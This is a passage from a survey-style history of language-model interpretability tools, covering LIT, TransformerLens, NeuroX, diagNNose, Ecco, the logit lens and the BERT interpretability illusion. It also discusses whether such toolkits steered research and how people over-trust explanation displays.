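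In the third case study, Tenney and colleagues tried to trace an error to training data. They used T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, to summarize news articles. They plotted each summary's ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, and picked a summary with a middling score. The summary contained the mistaken phrase "alastair cook was replaced as captain by former captain". The model had given "by" a probability of 28.7% at that point.

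They then searched the training data for the 25 examples whose internal vectors in T5 were most similar. These contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. Tenney and colleagues concluded that the training data had strongly biased the model towards the wrong phrase.

The evidence here is only suggestive. The search looks for similar examples, so for a sentence about a cricket captain it would probably return texts with the word "captain" whether or not they caused the error. Comparing the results with the neighbours of correct summaries would help, and retraining the model without the 25 examples would directly test whether they caused the error. The case study loosely follows the method of Seq2Seq-Vis, but it has no equivalent of the step in the German translation example where the analyst forced a different word.

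LIT was most useful in these cases when it helped the researchers test what they saw in a display, as they did by editing the film review and splitting the data by pronoun. Its neighbour search produced a hypothesis that still needed testing.

### Limits and a new name

In 2020 LIT could handle about 10,000 examples at once, and Tenney and colleagues recommended offline programs for larger datasets. LIT was also not much use for monitoring a model during training.

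LIT's compatibility with any framework also limits it, because it can use only what a model's `predict()` function returns. Methods that need access to the model's internals therefore take extra code. Integrated gradients, for example, requires running the model on blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any text, so the developer has to write code to pass them in. Captum and AllenNLP Interpret were more closely tied to their frameworks, which made such methods easier to run.

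Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group maintains LIT. The project's mailing list, *lit-annoucements*, gives the dates of its main versions. Version 0.3 added notebook support in April 2021, and version 0.4 added preliminary support for images and tabular data that November. With version 0.5, on 6 December 2022, PAIR renamed the Language Interpretability Tool the Learning Interpretability Tool. According to PAIR's *Releases*, the new name better fitted a tool no longer limited to text. Version 0.5 also improved performance on datasets of up to 100,000 examples, ten times the original limit.

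### Saliency for prompts

LIT's next big change, in version 1.1, was a display for generative models, where the text to debug is often the user's own prompt. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The user selects part of the model's answer, and LIT uses gradients to score every token before it, in both the prompt and the answer. It offers two methods, the length of the gradient and the gradient times the input, because both are fast enough for interactive use with a large model. The user can also enter an answer the model did not give, to see which parts of the prompt would favour it.

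A prompt may contain thousands of tokens, too many to read one by one, so LIT can group them into words, sentences, lines or paragraphs and add up the scores in each group. Adding up scores favours long segments. In a hypothetical example, a sentence of 20 tokens that score 0.05 each gets a total of 1, more than a one-token line that scores 0.6, even though that token scores 12 times as high as any in the sentence. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They didn't find it a serious problem in the cases they tried, although they call that evidence anecdotal.

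Their main example is an app that recommends dishes. The prompt contains three worked examples, each with a person's tastes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. For a new customer who likes cheese but can't eat eggs, the model's analysis correctly includes that quiche Lorraine contains eggs, but its recommendation is still: "You might not like it, but it's worth trying." The developer selects this recommendation and sees a dark highlight on a line in the second example. That line correctly explains that onion soup contains onions, which that customer dislikes, but the next line recommends the soup, probably because of a copying error.

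The saliency map highlighted the line above the mistake, so the developer still had to read the example and notice what was wrong. This is useful in a long prompt, and correcting the mistake and rerunning the model tests the diagnosis. The developer then also added an instruction to be clear about dietary restrictions, and the model answered "Not suitable for you". With two changes to the prompt, this answer alone can't show how much the correction contributed.

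In a second example, the model sets up a school mathematics problem correctly but gets the arithmetic wrong, and its saliency is spread evenly over the earlier answers. The developer suspects that the calculation notes in the prompt are interfering and removes them. The saliency then concentrates on the relevant numbers, but the model still gets the arithmetic wrong.

This fits the tool's stated purpose. Tenney and colleagues admit that most saliency methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and present them as guides to what is worth changing.

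By version 1.3, users could apply these prompt displays to models including Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral on Google's cloud service. Version 1.3.1, released on 20 December 2024 (Google, *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, 2024), was still the latest in July 2026. In March 2026 the project's page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still described the tool as under active development by a small team.

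### The link with TransformerLens

Some of the more recent work on LIT has come from outside Google. TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing the activations of language models, includes a module that connects these models to LIT. The TransformerLens documentation confirms the link, although LIT's page doesn't mention it. *Coverage for transformer_lens/lit/utils.py* (2026), a TransformerLens test report dated 30 April 2026, shows that the module was in the code by then.

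TransformerLens connects to LIT through the `spec()` system. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.lit.model module* describes a class that declares a model's inputs and outputs in LIT's format. The class returns the most probable next tokens, the residual stream at different layers, the attention weights of every head and the gradients for saliency maps. LIT can display these in its existing panels. The class also supplies the token embedding table for HotFlip.

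The `transformer_lens.lit` package in TransformerLens includes two datasets for well-known experiments. One contains unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a book to", which the model should complete with "John". The other repeats a passage and stops partway through the repetition, to test whether the model continues it. Users have to install LIT as an optional extra, and can then open it inside a notebook or run it as a separate server.

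The module lets TransformerLens users browse many examples, compare models and edit inputs in LIT's ready-made interface. They cannot replace activations there, so experiments such as activation patching still require code.

The class accepts only models loaded as a `HookedTransformer`, the library's original format. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a replacement, TransformerBridge, and a plan to remove `HookedTransformer` in the next major version. Unless someone adapts the LIT module to the new format, it will stop working once `HookedTransformer` is removed.

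## Libraries for reading neurons and hidden states, 2019–2021

LIT's map of a dataset compares whole vectors and doesn't show what a single entry responds to. Three libraries from 2019 to 2021, NeuroX, diagNNose and Ecco, gave researchers access to individual entries, often called neurons.

In NeuroX, a neuron is any entry of a hidden state, the vector that a layer produces for each token. In Ecco, the term covers only the numbers inside a feed-forward block just after the nonlinear step, which may, for example, set negative values to zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the same narrower definition.

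Ferrando and colleagues argue that these feed-forward numbers are more likely to have a meaning of their own. Suppose two entries are 3 and −1. Without a nonlinear step, nothing makes these entries special, because a network could store their sum and difference, 2 and 4, and recover the originals in the next matrix multiplication. Setting negatives to zero turns the original pair into 3 and 0 but leaves 2 and 4 unchanged, so they still give back 3 and −1. The choice of entries now affects the result, so training can favor entries that line up with useful distinctions.

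### How NeuroX ranks neurons

*NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018) describes a toolkit that records a model's activations and ranks its neurons by importance. The main ranking method comes from a companion paper, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), which tested it on recurrent networks for translation and language modelling, not on transformers.

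The method trains a probing classifier to predict a label, such as a part of speech, from the hidden state z of each word:

P(label l) = exp(θₗ · z) / Σₖ exp(θₖ · z)

Here θₗ contains one weight per neuron for label l, and the sum runs over all labels k. A neuron with a large positive or negative weight strongly influences the classifier, so NeuroX ranks neurons by the absolute size of their weights. During training, the method adds a penalty, λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂². The λ₁ term pushes the weights of uninformative neurons towards zero. The λ₂ term tends to spread weight across neurons that vary together, instead of putting it all on one.

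To rank neurons for several labels at once, the program starts with the neurons that have the largest absolute weights for each label, taking just enough to cover a small share of that label's total weight, then gradually raises that share. Suppose neurons A, B and C have absolute weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for nouns, and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for verbs. At a share of 50%, A enters the ranking for nouns and C for verbs, while B enters only when the share rises further.

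Dalvi and colleagues checked the ranking by keeping only the top-ranked or bottom-ranked neurons. In one test they set all other neurons to zero and reused the trained classifier, and in another they trained a new classifier on the neurons they had kept. The table shows the accuracy of predicting English parts of speech from a translation model's neurons. The classifier scored 93.5% with all neurons.

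| Neurons kept | Same classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The gap in the middle column is partly due to the selection method, because the top neurons are by definition the ones this classifier relies on most. In the more informative right-hand column, even the bottom 10% of neurons support an accuracy of 80.6%, so information about parts of speech is spread widely through the network. A rule that gives each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6%, so a probe can also do well by recognizing words, without any information about their role in the sentence.

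NeuroX can also rank neurons without labels. Dalvi and colleagues trained three translation models on different data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. Setting the top 50 neurons to zero lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while doing the same to the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. This test is better evidence that the neurons matter because it measures translation quality directly, but it doesn't identify what the neurons do.

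NeuroX users could colour a text by a neuron's activation or list the words that activate it most. The list for neuron 1925 in an English–French model contains the names of nine months and "presidential". Users could also set a neuron to zero or another value and see the new translation. In preliminary experiments, Dalvi and colleagues changed neuron values to switch output between present and past tense. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) later presented a broader version with several methods for ranking neurons.

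### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested a slightly modified version of NeuroX's label-based neuron ranking on a transformer, multilingual BERT. They compared it with two other rankings across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. The first, from earlier work, selects neurons with a classifier that assumes their values follow a normal distribution. The second, their own Probeless method, uses no classifier and ranks each neuron by how much its average value differs between labels, such as present and past tense.

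About half of the combinations of rankings and classifiers gave odd results. One classifier could do better with a random or even a reversed ranking than another did with the supposedly best neurons from its own ranking. A high score may therefore reflect a good classifier, or one that memorizes words, more than a good ranking.

They then changed the neurons inside BERT. In most combinations, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without affecting the predicted words. Instead of erasing values, they next shifted them towards another label:

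h ← h + α × (average for past − average for present)

The factor α was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the lowest. A shift succeeded if the model predicted the same word in a different form, such as "made" for "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons chosen by Probeless succeeded for 37% of words and caused other errors for about 12%. Setting the same neurons to zero never succeeded and caused errors for only 1%.

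Ablation can therefore miss neurons that the model does use. However, the shifts are very large. If a neuron averages 0.2 for the present and 0.8 for the past, shifting it by 8 times the difference moves it from 0.2 to 5, far above both averages. The experiment shows that these neurons can control a word's form, but it is less clear how much they do so at their normal values.

Probeless usually changed more words in the intended way than the classifier-based rankings did, and it usually needed fewer neurons. NeuroX's ranking still did well in some cases, such as English tense in the last layer, where it changed 51% of words correctly with 60 neurons, compared with 46% with 30 neurons for Probeless.

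### diagNNose

*diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) combined several of these steps in one library for recurrent networks and transformers. The library runs a model over a corpus and saves the activations to disk, so researchers can try many analyses without running the model again. It can also extract activations for selected tokens only, such as verbs.

The library trains probing classifiers on the saved activations and checks for memorization with a control task. The control task gives each word a random label, which the probe can learn only by memorizing words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy isn't good evidence that the activations represent grammar.

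Jumelet's case study tested whether models choose the right verb when another noun comes between it and the subject. With a plural subject and a singular name, as in "The women near John remember", DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model trained to imitate RoBERTa, preferred the correct plural verb in 32.4% of cases. With a singular common noun in place of the name, as in "The athletes beside the table approve", it did so in 85.3%. Because the intervening noun is singular in both cases, its number alone can't explain the errors, and names seem to cause particular trouble.

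DistilRoBERTa preferred "approves" to "approve" as the verb for "The athletes above Barbara". To find out why, Jumelet used diagNNose to attribute the logits of both verbs to the words in the phrase. The library tracks each token's contribution through the network's operations, and these contributions, plus a share for the model's fixed biases, add up to the logit. Jumelet concluded that "athletes" had contributed too little to outweigh the other tokens. Because the contributions must add up, something like this is true of every wrong answer. The attributions are useful for identifying which tokens pushed the model towards the singular, and replacing "Barbara" with other names would test that.

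### Ecco and groups of neurons

*Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) offered similar analyses as interactive displays in a notebook. It provided saliency maps for generated text two years before Inseq, but only for GPT-2 models. For example, when GPT-2 XL gives Shakespeare's birth year as the tokens "15" and "64", the user can point at each one to see which earlier tokens had the highest saliency scores.

Ecco also records feed-forward neurons. There are too many to view one at a time, so it groups them with non-negative matrix factorization. The activations form a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. The method looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is close to A:

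A ≈ WH

W records how strongly each neuron belongs to each group, or factor, and H records how active each factor is at each token. The invented example below has four neurons and two factors. A is in the four word columns, W is in the last two columns, and H is in the last two rows.

| | she | sold | his | car | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
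| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Neuron 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Factor 1** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | | |
| **Factor 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | | |

Neuron 4's activation at "his" is 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. Factor 1 is active at the two pronouns, and neurons 1, 2 and 4 belong to it. Real activations rarely factor exactly, so the program looks for the closest approximation. Alammar illustrates the method with 18,432 neurons and ten factors. For a text of 100 tokens, the user would see 1,000 numbers in H instead of more than 1.8 million in A.

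In a passage from *Notes from Underground*, one of ten factors from a model's first layer seemed to correspond to pronouns, and others corresponded to the beginning, middle or end of the text. The program had fitted these factors to that passage, so the pronoun factor might not correspond to pronouns in other texts. Applying the same W to a new text would be a simple way to check this.

Alammar also used Ecco to probe BERT for parts of speech. Probing accuracy with the feed-forward neurons fell from 93.3% in layer 1 to 84.7% in layer 3, while accuracy with the hidden states rose from 93.6% to 94.7%. Alammar suggests that different feed-forward blocks may store different parts of the information. But a hidden state also contains what earlier blocks and attention heads have added, so it can keep grammatical information even when one feed-forward block contributes little.

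### The logit lens

Another Ecco display shows how a model's ranking of possible next tokens changes from layer to layer. It uses the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Normally, a model applies its output matrix only to the last layer's hidden state to produce logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix after every layer, as if the model had stopped there.

This can work because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Leaving aside normalization, Ferrando and colleagues write the final logits as

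logits = (x + sum of attention outputs + sum of feed-forward outputs) × W_U

where x is the input embedding and W_U is the output matrix. Stopping early includes only the blocks so far. In a toy model with two-entry vectors, let the logit for "is" be the first entry and the logit for "are" the second. If the state after one layer is (2, 1), "is" leads. If the next layer adds (0, 3), the state becomes (2, 4) and "are" leads.

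Alammar gave DistilGPT-2, a small version of GPT-2, the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the ranks of "is" and "are" at each layer. "Is" ranked higher at the first five layers, and the correct "are" ranked higher only at the last. The earlier layers may already represent the plural in a form that the output matrix can't decode, since training requires only the last hidden state to work with that matrix. The ranks therefore don't establish that the model represents the plural only at the last layer.

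*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) supports this caution, reporting that the logit lens is unreliable and fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the method seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently. The display is good evidence of when a prediction becomes readable through the output matrix, but not of when the model first has the information.

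### An interpretability illusion

Lists of top words or sentences have a different weakness. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT-base on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset, a general Wikipedia sample, and novels. They looked for the sentences that produced the highest value at each entry of the final-layer vector for the marker that opens each input.

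Neuron 221's top sentences had a clear but different theme in each dataset. The Quora questions asked about songs, such as "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" The sentences from the question-answering dataset were about events and began with dates. In those from the novels, people were taking objects out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Someone who had seen only one of these lists would probably have reached a confident but wrong conclusion about the neuron's meaning.

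To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. They used the top sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, which are randomly weighted mixtures of all 768 entries. For comparison, they added 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

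| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets. The results for random directions undermine the usual interpretation just as much, because if an arbitrary mixture of entries produces patterns as often as a neuron does, a pattern is not evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

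Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so each supplies different top sentences. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Finally, some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

Some neurons had more general associations. The researchers sorted sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. In any one dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed this pattern, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets.

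The study mainly covers one vector per sentence in one layer, with an informal look at two earlier layers. The neurons it examines are entries of the hidden state. It doesn't test feed-forward neurons, which Ferrando and colleagues consider more likely to be meaningful and for which the illusion might be weaker.

The problem can affect any tool that explains a unit by its top examples, including NeuroX's word lists and exBERT's searches of a single corpus. Dalvi and colleagues based their list of months on translation data from United Nations documents, so the word "presidential" in it may reflect that source as much as the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Looking at moderate activations would also help, because the top ten sentences out of 164,246 Quora questions show only the extreme end of a neuron's range.

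It is still an open question whether individual neurons are interpretable because they respond strongly to single concepts. *ConceptTracer* (2026) calls this question central and says that methods for studying neurons this way remain underexplored. It measures the relation between neurons and predefined concepts instead of asking people to name a pattern in top examples. This avoids relying on annotators' guesses, but a neuron that matches a concept in one dataset could still fail to match it in another.

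### Functions that later libraries shared

The next table lists the functions that the original papers on the three libraries describe.

| Function | NeuroX | diagNNose | Ecco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record activations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train probing classifiers | Yes | Yes, with control tasks | Yes, with control tasks |
| Attribute a prediction to input tokens | – | Yes | GPT-2 models only |
| Follow a token's rank through the layers | – | – | Yes |
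| Set neurons to new values and rerun the model | Yes | – | – |

By 2019, NeuroX already offered both recording and intervention, which later became the core of TransformerLens. But its interventions set selected neurons to values that users had to choose. None of the three papers describes a general way to attach a hook at any point in a transformer or to copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Vig and colleagues needed that kind of copying for their 2020 experiment on gender bias.

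## How far the toolkits steered research

In 2020 a researcher with BERT and a few lines of code could look at the attention weights of all 144 heads, but copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another took custom code. People tend to study what they can easily see, so the tools of 2019 to 2021 may have influenced which questions researchers asked. This is plausible but hard to test, because the same questions could have been popular for other reasons.

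### How a tool could steer research

Toolkits steer research partly through the unit they display. BertViz shows one sentence at a time and divides the model into heads, so its users are likely to ask what a particular head does with a particular sentence. Saliency toolkits score each token, which encourages users to ask which word mattered. Neither display prompts users to ask how a head in layer 3 affects a head in layer 7.

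A tool can also influence which models people study. BertViz began with BERT and GPT-2, and Ecco could compute saliency for GPT-2 models only. If researchers choose a model because their software supports it, findings about "transformers" may rest on a few small networks. (The makers of nnsight, a later library, surveyed which models interpretability papers use.)

The time needed to test an idea may matter more than either. If one idea takes ten minutes to check in a viewer and another takes three working days of programming, a researcher could check more than a hundred ideas of the first kind in the time needed for one of the second. Even if both kinds are equally interesting, most published work will be on the first. Neel Nanda later wrote TransformerLens partly to reduce the programming time that the second kind requires.

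### Signs that the tools came first

Vig and Belinkov's paper on GPT-2 is the clearest example of a study that starts from a tool. They first present BertViz's three views, then measure the kinds of pattern these views show for one sentence across a whole corpus. But Vig had built BertViz, so the paper provides little evidence of how the tool affected anyone else.

There is better evidence that a display can raise a new question. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes a viewer that plots a head's query and key vectors for many tokens, with similar vectors close together. In some BERT heads the points form a spiral. Three of the experts the developers interviewed noticed the spirals at once and wondered how much of the shape came from word position alone. They probably would not have asked this after looking at lines between words. But they were trying out a tool in an interview, and the question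 may not have changed what they worked on afterwards.

Gender bias is a more doubtful example of a toolkit steering research. Vig used it both to demonstrate BertViz and in the 2020 intervention experiment. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a preprint of that experiment, introduces a general method and uses gender bias as its test case. Research on gender bias also predates BertViz, since *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* cites two 2018 studies on the topic.

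The remaining evidence concerns parts of the model that the tools left out and researchers neglected. The attention viewers did not display feed-forward blocks, which contain most of a layer's parameters. In an encoder layer of the original transformer, the two feed-forward matrices have 2 × 512 × 2,048 ≈ 2.1 million entries, while the four attention matrices (queries, keys, values and output) have 4 × 512 × 512 ≈ 1.05 million. BERT and GPT-2 keep this two-to-one ratio, so BertViz users saw the work of about a third of each layer's parameters.

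The dates fit the claim only loosely. Kobayashi and colleagues brought value vectors into the analysis of attention in 2020, a year after Vig's paper, without a viewer that displayed them. Geva and colleagues published an influential account of feed-forward blocks as a kind of memory in 2021, but other researchers had studied individual neurons in language models since 2017, and NeuroX had supported such work since 2018.

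Research on weights is more consistent with the claim that toolkits steered the field. The attention viewers did not show a head's weight matrices, and some of the researchers who did most to make weights a subject of study, a group around Chris Olah at OpenAI, had started with image models. But the tools may not be why weights were studied less. An attention weight seems to have an obvious meaning, that one word attends to another, while a matrix with a million unlabelled entries has none, so a viewer that displayed it might not have attracted many users.

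### Older questions and a shared library

The rival explanation is that the tools followed interests the field already had. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, trace focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks back to at least 2016, when most of them dealt with recurrent networks. Researchers were asking whether networks had learned grammar before BERT existed.

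exBERT shows research influencing a tool. Hoover and colleagues motivate it with earlier studies of grammar in transformers, including those by Clark, by Vig and Belinkov, and by Raganato and Tiedemann in 2018. They describe exBERT as a way to explore such findings interactively. Part of their case study concerns direct objects, which Clark and colleagues had already linked to a particular head.

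Hugging Face's model library could also have shaped both the tools and the studies, making them resemble each other even if neither influenced the other. The library returned attention weights but not queries and keys, which made the weights easy to study with or without a viewer and limited BertViz's neuron view to a few models. The popularity of BERT and GPT-2 could have had the same effect, since toolmakers and researchers both had good reasons to choose widely used models.

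For broad topics such as grammar and attention, this explanation seems better supported. The tools more likely affected smaller decisions, such as which heads someone looked at first.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

BertViz's neuron view, which shows query and key vectors, supports only BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, so it offers a possible test of whether the tool steered research. If it did, studies of query and key vectors should be more concentrated on those three models than studies of attention weights, which BertViz displays for many more models. The comparison is needed because the three models are popular anyway.

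| Evidence to collect | If the tools steered research | If they followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Models in studies of queries and keys | More concentrated on the three supported models than studies of attention weights | About as concentrated |
| Topics before and after a tool's release | A larger change for the models it supports | A similar change for all models |
| Researchers' notebooks and early drafts | The display comes before the question | The question comes before the display |

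Notebooks and drafts would be the most direct evidence of how far the toolkits steered research, but researchers seldom publish them. Interviews could partly replace them, although people may misremember where an idea came from. Download figures would measure how many people tried a tool, but most of them may only have looked around, as the visitors to the LSTMVis website did.

Citing a toolkit does not prove that it influenced the research. Hoover and colleagues cite BertViz and praise it for making exploration fast, but warn in the next sentence that attention alone can mislead. A paper may also cite a viewer only because it includes an image the viewer produced.

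### What citations and a survey measured

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure, on a much larger scale, how far research on interpretability and analysis had affected the rest of NLP. This differs from asking whether software affected interpretability research, but their methods show what citation data can support.

The study started with 9,248 papers from the ACL and EMNLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, including 477 on interpretability and analysis. Adding the papers that cited these or were cited by them produced a network of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. A classifier predicted the topic of each paper from outside the two conferences. In a hand-checked sample of 556 papers, every interpretability label was correct, but the classifier identified only 42% of the interpretability papers, so the study probably undercounts them.

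A few famous papers can dominate a citation total, so Mosbach and colleagues compared papers in pairs. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 has a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from that year, compared with 50% for an even match. Interpretability papers were also cited in other areas. Among papers whose topic the conferences had recorded, interpretability papers received 2,283 citations, of which only 846 (37%) came from other interpretability papers.

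Other papers cited influential interpretability work mostly as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results. Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most cited papers on other topics. Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic papers, labeled 22 of them as strongly influenced by interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the most influential NLP research acknowledges findings from interpretability but probably isn't driven by them. The influence was easier to see among less cited papers. Over a third of the papers on other topics that were strongly influenced by the ten most cited interpretability papers proposed new methods.

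The survey covered how interpretability research affected respondents' own work. It ran from March to June 2024 and drew 138 responses, 61% of them from people who did not work on interpretability.

| Effect on respondents' work | Work on interpretability | Work on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

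Only nine people said it had no effect. Most agreed that NLP progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not that it would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than others did, perhaps because they know its weaknesses or because outsiders read only the best-known papers. The sample may over-represent people who care about the subject, since Mosbach and colleagues recruited through their own networks, social media and mailing lists.

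One answer option on the form was that interpretability research adds useful tools for visualizing, evaluating or understanding a model. Mosbach and colleagues report percentages for the three effects in the table but not for this one. Even a high percentage would show only that people found the tools useful, not whether the tools had changed what they studied.

Survey respondents named papers that had influenced their work, and Mosbach and colleagues sorted the 29 named more than once by theme, allowing several themes per paper. Analysis of internal representations appeared in 34% of them, probing in 24%, attention in 21%, and interventions and attribution (scoring inputs, as saliency maps do) in 17% each. If the best-known viewers had largely determined what researchers studied, attention would probably rank higher. However, the figures reflect what respondents remembered in 2024, and the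 21% for attention represents only six papers.

The citation study also left out the BlackboxNLP workshop, machine learning conferences, blogs and forums. Much of the newer work on model internals appeared on those blogs and forums, written by people who had little contact with NLP.

### Two communities that formed apart

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits in image models from saliency maps, which then dominated interpretability research on images. NLP researchers were already using attention, probing, neuron analysis and interventions. When Olah's group, by then at the AI company Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, its approach continued that work, although many newcomers did not know this.

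Many of these newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity had drawn them to the subject. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. NLP researchers published at their own conferences, and many didn't know the other community existed.

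Both NLP researchers and mechanistic researchers missed things. Nanda's popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Newer work with probing classifiers also ran into problems that NLP researchers had discussed years earlier, such as the lack of proper baselines and of tests that change the model. NLP researchers had mostly described heads one at a time, whereas mechanistic researchers explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, so that a model given "A B A B A" predicts "B".

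When mechanistic researchers began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers publicly complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods. Wiegreffe took part in the 2019 dispute over attention, so this history comes from the NLP side. A later survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), adds the reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into models than earlier work had.

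The split between NLP and mechanistic researchers offers a rough way to judge how much the tools mattered. Many mechanistic researchers had not come through NLP, so they were less likely to have learned the subject from BertViz or AllenNLP Interpret. They still studied attention heads and neurons, and later returned to gradient-based scores. This suggests that the structure of a transformer leads people to these units with or without a particular viewer. But mechanistic researchers also took an interest in combinations of heads, as one would expect if BertViz had encouraged NLP researchers to look at heads separately. Neither inference is secure, because the two groups also differed in aims and training, and some mechanistic researchers may have used the NLP tools.

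### Over-trust in displays

A tool can also affect research by making people stop asking questions. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use explanation software to find problems the researchers had planted.

They used US census data from 1994 and models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average in the data. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it made predicted income jump at age 38. They also split one type of employer into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt.", and planted several other faults.

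Eleven data scientists then explored a model with one of two tools. One displayed a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, such as age or education. The other used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Four noticed the strange ages and one the duplicated employers. Yet the participants rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38, couldn't explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

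A follow-up survey of 197 people showed about half of them altered displays in which the least important features appeared as the most important, and the reverse. These people had less confidence in the model, so they weren't accepting just any chart. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and no less willing to deploy the model. For each type of chart, about half of the participants misunderstood what the scores meant, and no more than 5.6% could describe them accurately. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were more reluctant to use the model.

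Kaur and colleagues used tabular data and did not test attention viewers or language models. Their participants were also judging whether a model was ready for use, whereas a researcher who publishes a claim about BERT has reviewers and more time. So although the results don't show that BertViz users made the same mistakes, they do show that trained people can be confident about a chart they have misread, and that a tool's popularity can add to that confidence. According to Kaur et al. (2024), several later studies of practitioners and ordinary users also found that people misused and over-trusted such tools.

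### The account of a shift to intervention

Kadem and Zheng describe the history of attention research as a "paradigm shift" from visualization to intervention. In their account, early visualization tools led people to treat attention patterns as explanations. Jain and Wallace, among others, then showed that the patterns could mislead, Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones, and Jacovi and Goldberg made faithfulness testable. They credit this work with leading researchers to remove attention heads and measure the effect.

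The order of events doesn't fit this story. Voita and colleagues released their pruning study in May 2019, a month before Vig's main BertViz paper. Kadem and Zheng also write that Michel and colleagues applied the ideas of Jacovi and Goldberg, but Jacovi and Goldberg's paper came out a year later, in 2020. Researchers could intervene on neural language systems even earlier. Seq2Seq-Vis let users overwrite attention weights in 2018, and NeuroX let them change neurons.

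Some of the evidence is also wrong. Kadem and Zheng report that Clark and colleagues confirmed a hierarchy of grammatical heads in BERT by removing heads, but Clark and colleagues measured attention patterns and trained probes, and Saphra and Wiegreffe class their work as correlational. Kadem and Zheng also don't count how many papers used each approach in each year, which they would need to do to show a shift across the whole field.

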